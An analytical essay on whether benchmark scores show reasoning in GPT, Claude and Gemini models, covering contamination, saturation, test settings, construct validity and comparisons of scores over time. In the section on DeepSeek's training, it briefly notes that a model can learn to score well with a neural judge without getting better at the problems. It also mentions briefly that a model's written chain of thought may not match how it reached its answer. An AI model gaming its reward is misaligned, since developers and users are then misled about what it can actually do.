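# Do reasoning benchmark scores show reasoning? OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models compared over time

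## Reasoning benchmarks and the three model families

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare how well AI models reason. The models are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce answers a piece at a time. When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announces a new model, it usually reports benchmark scores, most of them higher than the previous model's. Tests that every model failed in 2021 now look easy, and developers have stopped reporting scores on some of them.

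In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (November 2025), Deveci and Ataman of Middle East Technical University asked whether surpassing a benchmark demonstrates reasoning, or whether we are tracking numbers "divorced from the capabilities we claim to measure". They collected the official scores of three model families, each made up of one developer's successive models: OpenAI's GPT and o-series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. They leaned towards doubting that surpassing a benchmark demonstrates reasoning.

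### From a word problem to a percentage

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 word problems that a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve. About 7,500 are for training and 1,000 for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the solver has to work out how many each person eats. Four batches of 24 make 96 cookies, and 96 divided by 16 is 6.

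The scoring program checks only the final answer, so a model gets the point only if it ends on 6. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 test problems correctly scores 90%, and that percentage appears in the announcement.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and divided each into an ability, a task, a metric and a claim, which is what people conclude from the score. For GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer school word problems, and the metric is exact match, meaning that the model's answer must equal the stored one. In the review, 81% of benchmarks used exact match at least partly. It takes little computation and, once the rules are set, no human judgement.

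Checking answers does need rules, though. For MATH, a harder set of competition problems, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) had to specify in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same answer, that units are optional and that the factors of a polynomial may come in any order.

More seriously, bad reasoning can produce a correct answer, as Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a model that left out the dozens and the 16 people and just added 4 and 2 would also get 6 and be marked correct.

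### The same model under different test settings

A score depends on both the model and the test settings: the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the computing budget. Developers mostly report single-attempt accuracy, often written pass@1, which is the share of problems a model solves with one try at each. Cobbe and colleagues also measured the share a model solved at least once in 100 tries, a much more lenient standard.

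Prompts matter partly because they specify the form of the answer. In Inspect's *GPQA*, a version of a multiple-choice science test for the UK government's evaluation software, the model must reply with only the word "ANSWER" and a letter. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, gives no credit on that test for a reply in the wrong form. Three older models averaged between 13% and 15% on it, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Their replies were badly formatted, so the scores are a poor measure of how much science they knew.

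The tools and budget a model is given can change the task. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lets models write and run Python code on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and ends each attempt at one million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). A model working without code, or with a tenth of that budget, would be taking a different test, even though both would be called FrontierMath.

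Scores for the same model can differ widely between testers. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test. Epoch AI ran the model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. Epoch AI attributes the gap to test settings but could not find the exact cause, because testers often don't report the prompt or the temperature (how much randomness goes into choosing each word).

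### Chain of thought and reasoning models

One setting, the use of a chain of thought, became so important that developers built it into the models. A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, such as the two lines of arithmetic about Beth's cookies. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt of PaLM, a large Google model. PaLM then wrote out its own steps, which was enough to achieve the best GSM8K result of the time.

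Earlier evidence on whether writing out steps helps models was mixed. Cobbe and colleagues found that a small version of GPT-3 solved 20.6% of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its solution and 5.2% when it answered directly. But Hendrycks and colleagues found that accuracy on the harder MATH problems fell when models wrote steps first. Wei's team found that the benefit appears in sufficiently large models, which may explain the conflicting results.

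A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it produces. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that the model therefore cannot run a search whose length depends on the problem within a single token. Writing down partial results should help because the model can read them back and continue from there, so a harder problem can get more steps.

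A reasoning model is one trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI introduced its first, o1, in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024). According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning teaches o1 to use its chain of thought productively.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek published its own training method a few months later, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since revised) describes the stages. In the core loop, the model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer is known, and a program checks each one by matching the final answer or running the code. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. It also rewards attempts that keep the thinking and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as judge during this phase because a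 model can learn to score well with such a judge without getting better at the problems.

The accuracy reward in this method depends on the result, as a benchmark score does. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the evaluation works in nearly the same way as the training check. A program reads the final answer from a marked box and compares it with the correct one. High scores from a model trained this way are unsurprising, and they don't show whether its steps are sound.

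### The three families from 2023 to 2026

The comparison starts with OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), Google's Gemini Ultra (December 2023) and Anthropic's Claude 3 (March 2024). These models could write out steps, but they were not what were later called reasoning models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 followed during 2024.

After o1, the three companies took different approaches to reasoning models. OpenAI kept GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1 separate from its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, until it combined the two lines in GPT-5 in August 2025. Anthropic made long thinking an option within a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025 and kept the option in Claude 4 that May. Google tried long thinking in Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking before releasing the Gemini 2.5 models in 2025. A score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore ambiguous unless the reader knows whether thinking was on. Deveci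 and Ataman list Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite twice each, once with thinking and once without.

Their list ends with GPT-5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Releases then came faster. The *GPQA Diamond* page of the directory There's An AI For That has test results for GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025, for Gemini 3 Deep Think and Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026, and for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 from April 2026. By late November 2026, the current models were GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

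### The tests

Most of the evidence about these models' reasoning comes from nine benchmarks. For benchmarks with separate training and test questions, the table gives the total and the test portion.

| Benchmark | Year | Questions | Format | Ability claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 2019 | 70,000 (10,000 test) | Choose one of four endings to a passage | Commonsense inference |
| MMLU | 2020 | 15,908 (14,079 test) | Four options, 57 subjects | World knowledge and problem solving |
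| GSM8K | 2021 | 8,500 (1,000 test) | Short numerical answer | Multi-step mathematical reasoning |
| MATH | 2021 | 12,500 (5,000 test) | Exact mathematical answer | Mathematical problem solving |
| AIME | Yearly; 2024 and 2025 papers widely used | 30 a year, in two papers | Whole number from 0 to 999 | Competition mathematics |
| GPQA Diamond | 2023 | 198 | Four options | Graduate-level scientific reasoning |
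| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | 2,500, plus a private set | 24% multiple choice, the rest exact answers | Expert-level academic knowledge and reasoning |
| FrontierMath | 2024; corrected 2026 | 338 (295 in Tiers 1–3, 43 in Tier 4) | Exact answer, submitted as code | Advanced mathematical reasoning |
| ARC-AGI | 2019; later versions since | 1,000 in the first version | Complete a coloured grid from a few examples | Inferring an unfamiliar rule |

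Unlike the other benchmarks, AIME is a real exam, which American school students take to qualify for the national mathematics olympiad. Some sources list GPQA Diamond as having 448 questions, but that is the size of the larger GPQA set.

The human scores reported for these tests need careful interpretation because they depend on who took the test. On GPQA Diamond, experts in the field score about 65% and non-experts with web access about 34%, according to *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026). For MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues tested only six university students, giving each 20 problems, one hour and no calculator. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18 right, and a student who disliked mathematics got 8. "Human level" on MATH could therefore mean 40% or 90%.

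### How a test gets passed, dropped and replaced

A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Both shorten a benchmark's useful life, and this was already happening before any of the three model families existed in its present form.

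HellaSwag was built to replace SWAG, a 2018 benchmark that asked models to pick the most likely next event after a video caption. People scored 88% on SWAG and the best models scored under 60%, but Google's BERT soon passed 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT had done this by retraining it with the caption removed, leaving only the four endings. It still chose correctly 74.8% of the time, and 60.4% when the words of each ending were also scrambled, against 25% for guessing. BERT had largely learned to tell human-written endings from machine-written ones. HellaSwag used wrong endings that were harder to detect, and BERT scored 47.3% on it while people scored 95.6%.

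Models also quickly reached high scores on general-knowledge tests. They beat the human score on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, in about a year, and on its harder successor, SuperGLUE, about as quickly. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) said their new test, MMLU, would probably be an "enduring and informative goalpost". Within five years the leading models scored above 90%, which Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave as their reason for building a new test in *Humanity's Last Exam*. They were less hopeful about how long theirs would last, and thought models might plausibly pass 50% on it by the end of the year.

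Forecasts were worse in mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues extrapolated in 2021 that a model would need around 10^35 parameters (its adjustable numbers) to reach 40% on MATH by increasing size alone. They called that impractical and said new methods would be necessary. Such methods followed, and Epoch AI later added AIME-style problems to its own tests because even the hardest level of MATH was approaching saturation. FrontierMath was supposed to stay difficult for longer. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an account by one of FrontierMath's problem writers, reports that models solved 2% at launch and that people expected them to stay below 5% for years. Models reached 10 to 25% within months, and the organisers commissioned the harder Tier 4.

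Developers also quietly stop reporting some benchmarks. Deveci and Ataman found that once a model family scores high on a benchmark, its developer tends to report that benchmark less often for later models, or not at all. This is reasonable, because a saturated test no longer distinguishes between models, but it leaves readers without a continuous series of scores to track progress over several years.

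Deveci and Ataman emphasize the fall in scores when a harder test arrives, and take it as a sign that the earlier success was partly specific to the earlier test. Some of the fall comes from how the harder test is built. For Humanity's Last Exam, contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and only questions that the models failed went on to human review, about 13,000 out of more than 70,000 logged attempts. Phan and colleagues themselves say that the low scores are partly by design. A poor first result on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the models could not reason on the old one. Later gains are also hard to interpret, because better models and contamination can both produce them, and Deveci and Ataman concede that which of them matters more is "generally unknown".

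## Deciding what claim a score has to support

Suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K, the set of school word problems. Someone could cite that score in support of four different claims:

1. The model answers these questions.
2. It answers other questions of the same kind.
3. It reaches its answers by valid steps.
4. It has a general ability to reason, which carries over to unfamiliar problems.

The score is almost enough to show whether the model answers these questions. Each of the other claims needs a different kind of additional evidence.

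### Taking 95% through the four claims

Even the claim about these questions holds only for the test settings of the run, and it assumes that the answer key and the scoring are right. Beyond that there is little to dispute, but the claim is of little interest by itself. The answer key already contains the number of Beth's cookies each person eats, so nobody needs a model to work it out. People care about the score because they expect it to indicate something else.

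The most modest claim beyond the test itself is that the model can solve other questions of the same kind, here school word problems. This assumes that the test problems are a fair sample of such problems and that the model has not seen them before. Bean and colleagues give AIME as an example of an unrepresentative sample. Candidates may not use calculators, so the examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score doesn't predict success with larger numbers. One direct check is to write new problems to the same specification. When researchers did this for GSM8K, scores dropped significantly, probably because of contamination, according to Bean and colleagues.

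Exact match can't show that a model's steps are valid, since bad steps can end on the right number. A person or a program has to check the steps. Even then, the steps a model writes may not be the ones that produced its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found this mismatch on ordinary prompts.

The largest claim is that a model has a general ability to reason, and readers easily assume it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns that people understand "reasoning" in a model as they would in a person, and so expect related abilities too. That inference is often fair for a child, because psychologists have spent decades finding out which abilities go together in people, but nobody has comparable knowledge of language models. The 95%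 score would support this claim only if the model also did well on other kinds of reasoning, such as deduction and planning, and on problems unlike those in its training data.

One of these claims can be true of a model without the others being true. A model might solve every GSM8K problem by valid steps and still fail a logic puzzle. Another might do well on unfamiliar problems by a method nobody can follow.

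### What counts as reasoning

The claim that matters most depends on what a person means by reasoning, and researchers disagree about that. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) includes interviews with several of them.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says of AI models that it is "more interesting and more productive to talk about what they can do" than how they do it. Yet in the same article he also makes a claim about process when he says that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. As evidence he pointed to the model's published chain of thought, but the published text was a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model.

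Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants a model to get the right answer for the right reason, because otherwise people can't trust it in areas where they can't check its answers. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects, as a working hypothesis, that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval" from their training data, which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google cares whether a system can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever people call that.

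François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, argues that intelligence should be tested by how well a system generalises to problems it could not have prepared for, because skill at a familiar task may reflect only practice.

These positions are closer than they look. A program that stored the GSM8K answers would score 100%, but nobody in this debate would say that it reasons. Someone who judges only by results can reject it because it would fail on the next word problem. That standard requires success on new problems, which is most of what Chollet asks for. The remaining dispute is about a system that does well on everything people have tried, by means they don't understand. Mitchell's worry is partly about results too, since a bad method may fail without warning on an untried problem. The worry should shrink as the system solves more new and varied problems, though it never quite disappears.

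Bean and colleagues suggest that when there is no agreed definition, benchmark authors should at least state what doesn't count. Their example is that repeating memorised answers is not reasoning, which everyone quoted above could probably accept.

### The sceptical case and the moving standard

*Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, February 2025) concludes that benchmark scores are a poor guide to general ability and that language models lack robust reasoning. The evidence for the first conclusion is much stronger.

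Fodor distrusts the scores mainly because developers choose a model's design, training data and settings with benchmarks in mind, so a score can rise without any gain in the underlying ability. Psychologists know the same effect from IQ tests, where coaching raises people's scores on the part they practise and those scores then predict other performance less well. Fodor expects the problem to be worse with models, because developers can fit a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can coach a person.

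Fodor also objects that a task which requires reasoning from people may not require it from a machine. FrontierMath's creators said that their problems demand deep understanding and creative insight. Fodor replies that this may be true for mathematicians but is an open question for models, especially when only the final answer is scored. On GPQA, human experts did four times as well as non-experts on the difficult questions and only twice as well on the easier ones, while models scored about the same on both. Fodor infers that models probably answer the questions differently from people. That seems right, although it doesn't mean that the models' method is shallow.

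The most instructive experiment in Fodor's paper for the conclusion that models lack robust reasoning involves BERT, the Google model that had beaten SWAG. Researchers trained BERT on logical deduction problems generated by one algorithm, and it was almost perfect on new problems from the same algorithm. They then tested it on problems from a second algorithm. These problems came from the same space and looked no different to a person, but accuracy fell, nearly to chance on the harder ones, because BERT had learned statistical quirks of the first algorithm's output. Its near-perfect score on unseen questions therefore did not support even the claim that it could solve questions of the same kind.

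But BERT is a small, old model, and most of Fodor's other evidence comes from GPT-4 or earlier systems. Fodor acknowledged that reasoning models were too new for much evaluation and argued instead from how they seemed to work, which was by writing many candidate solutions and picking one using learned rules of thumb. DeepSeek described a different method, which relies on checked answers. Since then, Quanta Magazine reports, reasoning models have won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Superficial tricks that fail outside the training data don't easily explain those results. But the results are impressive largely because the problems were new, so they don't restore confidence in benchmark scores.

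Defenders of the models commonly reply that sceptics move the standard. Sceptics say a task needs intelligence, then decide it never did once a machine can do it. Fodor's paper is open to this reply because it lists chess, Go, theorem proving and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as things that machines have managed without general intelligence. If every success counts as proof that the task was easier than it looked, no result could favour the models.

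But people can also change their minds about a task for good reasons. A chess computer beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s by brute-force search, and it could do nothing else. People who had thought that chess required general intelligence learned that it didn't. It is fairer for critics to state their standard beforehand, and Fodor partly does. Fodor asks for success on tasks outside the training data, new combinations of things already learned, and steady performance when the format or an irrelevant detail changes. A model can pass or fail each of these tests. Fodor's further claim, that reasoning models only mimic the steps of reasoning, is harder to test because it is unclear what performance would refute it.

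Defenders can also change their argument. Bubeck dismissed critical results from researchers at Apple as "wrong", blaming a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He may be right, but someone has to repeat the experiment to find out, and Bubeck himself said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

### Three accounts of construct validity

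Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people long before anyone tested a language model. A construct is an ability or trait, such as reasoning, that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from test results. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the construct. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, uses LinkedIn's puzzles as an everyday example of a test that lacks construct validity. LinkedIn tells people who finish the puzzles quickly that they are smarter than 95% of CEOs, but a fast time doesn't support that claim.

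Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They imagined a test meant to measure proneness to anxiety. If it does, people with high scores should seem more tense to their friends, and painful electric shocks should disrupt their thinking more. In their example, scores correlate with these outcomes at 0.45 and 0.55 respectively. If the test instead measured academic ambition, scores should correlate with social class and career aims, but in the example they hardly do. Those weak correlations also support interpreting the scores as a measure of proneness to anxiety.

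Cronbach and Meehl thought this work necessary only where no outside criterion and no agreed body of content defines the quality being measured. To claim from GSM8K scores that a model can solve other school word problems, a researcher needs to show that the test samples such problems well, but doesn't need a theory of reasoning. A claim about general reasoning ability does require this work, because nobody has an agreed list of everything that counts as reasoning.

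Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning people give to a score, not to the test itself. On this account, it makes little sense to ask whether GSM8K is valid. A score of 95% may support the claim that a model can do school mathematics but not the claim that it can reason. Messick described two kinds of error. A test may be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct it is meant to measure, or its scores may partly reflect something else. One form of the second error is "construct-irrelevant easiness", as when a musician in a sight-reading exam is given a piece they have already practised. Contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training, has the same effect.

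*An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990) turned this idea into a procedure. Researchers write out the reasoning that leads from the score to the conclusion, find its assumptions, and collect evidence on the doubtful ones. Kane complained that testers had plenty of advice on how to gather each kind of evidence but very little on which kind to gather, so they were tempted to gather whatever was easiest. A researcher who wanted to claim general ability from the 95% score and only ran GSM8K five more times would be making this mistake.

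*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Suppose one model gets 95% on GSM8K and another gets 80%. The test measures reasoning only if reasoning ability is a real property of the models and a difference in it produces the gap. If the gap arose because one model had been trained on more of the questions, the test would not have measured reasoning, however well its scores agreed with those of other tests. Borsboom and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study how the attribute produces the scores.

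### Freiesleben's case for a network

Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He objects to the causal account because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving as people do when they reason. Researchers who study models' internals have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. He also objects that Messick and Kane's approach makes validity depend on too many considerations, including the ethical consequences of using a test, and gives little help in working out what reasoning is.

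Freiesleben's own procedure starts with the network and then turns to benchmarks. He borrows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each reasoning task, such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism or planning a search, and take a weighted average of the scores. With equal weights, a model that scored 95%, 60% and 40% on those three tasks would get 65% for reasoning. The researchers would then check whether, across many models, reasoning scores rise with working memory and are unrelated to emotional intelligence, as the theory predicts.

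This would be a clear improvement on inferring general ability from one test. It is also feasible, since giving many tests to one model is much easier than giving them to one person. But the theory describes humans, and reasoning may relate differently to a model's other abilities. Freiesleben accepts this but still starts from the human theory, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly its ordinary meaning.

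Results are harder to interpret when they don't fit the theory. Some studies suggest that language models reason well but have poor working memory, which contradicts the human pattern. Either the benchmarks are faulty or the theory is wrong for models, and we can't tell which from the data alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because machine-learning researchers have little practice in validating them. That is a sensible rule of thumb, but it leaves researchers a good deal of freedom to protect a conclusion they favour.

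Cronbach and Meehl acknowledged another limit, which is that a network can validate a test only for people who accept that network. If one psychologist defines aggressiveness as open attack and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence can lead them to opposite conclusions about whether a test measures aggressiveness. Bubeck and Mitchell would presumably draw different networks for reasoning, and writing those networks down would clarify their disagreement but not settle it.

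Benchmark scores can also correlate when reasoning isn't the cause. Developers who train a model on a lot of test-like material may raise its scores on every benchmark in the network at once, and the results could then look much as the theory predicts. Such scores would fail Borsboom's demand for a cause. Freiesleben answers that real causes, if they exist, will produce correlations, so the right pattern is at least a necessary sign. That is true, but the pattern alone doesn't establish that the benchmarks measure reasoning.

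The method's record in psychology is not reassuring either. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have used networks to quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* goes further and proposes replacing nomological networks with pragmatic theories, which researchers would judge by how well they explain things. Freiesleben can fairly reply to Schimmack that the cost of testing people held the method back, and that models are much cheaper to test.

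His objection to Messick and Kane is weaker. Shepard (2016) recommends organising validation around particular uses of a test, which limits how many considerations are relevant. Freiesleben also grants that Kane calls for a network when the construct is theoretical. He adds that the three accounts may complement each other, which seems the better view. Kane's procedure suits a reader who has one score and wants to know how much it supports. The claim about general ability requires a network, and the claim about valid steps requires the study of processes that Borsboom asked for.

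### How benchmark authors justify their tests

Few benchmark developers do anything so thorough. Bean and colleagues began their review with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining articles and kept 445. Reasoning was the subject of 18.5% of them.

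About 78% of the articles defined the ability they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the ability has many possible definitions or no clear one, so only about 41% of all the articles gave a widely agreed definition. The reviewers found some evidence of validity in 53.4% of the articles, but an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want could be enough. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

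These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 articles, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about 76% of the time. The percentages are therefore not precise enough to tell whether contested definitions make up slightly less or slightly more than half. The corpus ends in 2024, too early to include Humanity's Last Exam, and leaves out tests that companies release without peer review.

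Bean's team also used GSM8K as a worked example. They approved of its clear scope, newly written problems and use of repeated runs, but wanted an analysis of the errors models make and a held-out test set, kept unpublished so that developers can't train on it. Cobbe and colleagues had attributed the difficulty of the problems to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean's team wanted to know how much each contributes. They concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, although contamination has probably helped to raise scores over the years. But they thought Cobbe and colleagues should have explained the step from school mathematics to logical reasoning.

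## Putting the three families' scores side by side

Most of the scores people quote for GPT, Claude and Gemini models come from the developers' own launch announcements. Each announcement compares a new model with its predecessor and a few rivals, on tests the developer chose. Comparing all three families over several years requires combining scores from many such documents, and small decisions about how to combine them can change which family seems to be ahead.

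### Building a comparison from launch reports

Deveci and Ataman collected scores for 10 versions of Claude, 10 of Gemini and 22 OpenAI systems from 21 official documents, which they consulted in August 2025. The OpenAI systems include ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with Deep Research, which are products that search the web and use other tools, so their scores don't belong in the same column as those of models used without tools.

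Access to tools can be enough to decide a comparison. The Day After AI's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2* gives the scores on AIME 2025, the competition papers for American school students. In December 2025 OpenAI reported 100% for GPT-5.2 without tools. Google had reported 95% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools and 100% when the model could run code. OpenAI therefore leads by five points when neither model uses tools, but the two tie if Google's score with code is used. The comparison without tools is fairer, although five points on a 30-question test is only one or two questions.

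The number of attempts can matter more. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 (85 problems) in one attempt, and 46% (134 problems) at least once in 32 attempts. Comparing that 46% with another model's single-attempt score would credit GPT-5 with 49 more problems than it solved in one attempt.

A test can also change while its name stays the same. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, combines results from several benchmarks into one number, its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, reports scores on version 4.1.1 of that index of 61.2 for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Two months later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra level with a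 model that scored 57. Artificial Analysis had probably revised the index, since GPT-6 Astra had presumably not got worse. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's next model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 in November. A reader who assumed the index had not changed would conclude that Claude Fable 5.2 was slightly worse than Claude Fable 5.1.

A usable comparison needs the test version, the tools and the number of attempts next to every score. If a developer gives no score, leaving a blank is better than borrowing the nearest available number. The comparison can include an outside tester's score if the tester's name appears with it. Mixing developers' and outside testers' scores without labels can mislead readers, since Anthropic's and Epoch AI's scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond differ by ten points.

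### The 52 benchmarks in use up to August 2025

From the official documents Deveci and Ataman drew up a list of 52 benchmarks and sorted them into seven types of reasoning. Counting the entries in their list gives this distribution:

| Type of reasoning | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal (questions about images or video) | 13 | MMMU, ChartQA |
| Specific to language models (tool use, following instructions, factual accuracy, safety) | 13 | TAU-bench, IFEval |
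| Mathematical | 8 | GSM8K, MATH, FrontierMath |
| General knowledge | 7 | MMLU, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Programming | 7 | HumanEval, SWE-bench Verified |
| Reading comprehension and question answering | 3 | DROP, AI2 Reasoning Challenge |
| Commonsense and logical | 1 | HellaSwag |

Some of these benchmarks only loosely test reasoning. SimpleQA asks short factual questions, and IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions, such as using a required format. Logical reasoning, which many people would consider central, is grouped with common sense, and the only test in that category asks models to choose the most likely ending to a passage. The developers' launch reports up to 2025 therefore contain very little direct evidence about deduction.

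Some of the 52 benchmarks also overlap. MATH-500 is a selection of problems from MATH, SWE-Lancer Diamond is part of SWE-Lancer, and MGSM is 250 GSM8K problems translated into ten languages. A model that improves on GSM8K should improve on MGSM almost automatically, so high scores on both are not independent successes.

Deveci and Ataman list the wrong size for two benchmarks. They give GPQA Diamond 448 questions, which is the size of the full GPQA set. They also give SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, the full SWE-bench set's 2,294 problems, when it has 500. The mistakes don't affect the rest of the analysis, but they would mislead anyone working out how many questions separate two models.

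Deveci and Ataman call a benchmark saturated if any model in the three families has an official score of at least 80%, although a test can often still be used to distinguish the top models at that level. The threshold is also harder to reach on some tests than on others. A model that guesses would average about 25% on a four-option test but near zero on FrontierMath.

By this rule, models had passed 27 of the 52 benchmarks. Most of these tested mathematics, general knowledge, reading comprehension or common sense. Programming and the skills specific to language models were harder, with few scores above 80%.

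Deveci and Ataman then looked at the ages of the 25 that remained. Fifteen dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier. They concluded that nearly all benchmarks released before 2025 had already been passed. Their own list doesn't quite support that:

| Year of benchmark | Listed | Passed | Not passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 89% |
| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
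| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 17% |
| All | 52 | 27 | 25 | 52% |

Models had passed 24 (71%) of the 34 benchmarks from before 2025. "Nearly all" is a fair description only of those from before 2024. The corrected figures still show that tests become outdated quickly, since models had passed half of the benchmarks from 2024 by August 2025.

Deveci and Ataman's paper also has smaller inconsistencies. They describe the two oldest surviving benchmarks, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, as dating from before 2023, but their list dates EgoSchema to 2023. They write that the three developers took up no new reading-comprehension tests after 2023, but their list puts ECLeKTic, from 2025, in that category. They date the programming test LiveCodeBench to 2025 in the list and 2024 in the references. Moving it to 2024 would change the 71% by at most about two percentage points.

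A more serious problem is that the list includes only benchmarks that appear in launch reports, and developers have little reason to report an old test on which their models still do badly. ARC-AGI, the coloured-grid test from 2019, is missing from the 52, although it was one of the best-known tests that were hard for language models. The pass rate among older benchmarks is therefore high partly because of which ones developers kept reporting. Deveci and Ataman's count describes the tests in the developers' reports well, but it can't show that models had mastered nearly every benchmark that existed before 2025.

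### Scores from late 2024 to September 2026

MMLU, the 57-subject knowledge test, is of little use for tracking later models because the leading ones all score above 88% on it, as Voss notes. Neither MMLU nor MATH appears in the tables OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra. The tests that still distinguished between models after 2024 were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, above all FrontierMath, and, for a while, AIME.

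Epoch AI runs FrontierMath itself, which makes its results easier to compare across families than the developers' own. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives an early result on the hardest problems, and The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's results from June 2026. The table below combines these with the developers' figures. A blank cell doesn't mean nobody ran the test.

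| Released | Model | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | 65% | | | | Anthropic |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | | | | 29%, one attempt | | Epoch AI |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | | | | | 13% | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 95%; 100% with code | | | | | The Day After AI |
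| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | | | | under 10% | The Decoder |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 100%, no tools | | | | | The Day After AI |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | | | 46.9%, no tools | | | Voss |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | | | | about 75% | The Decoder |
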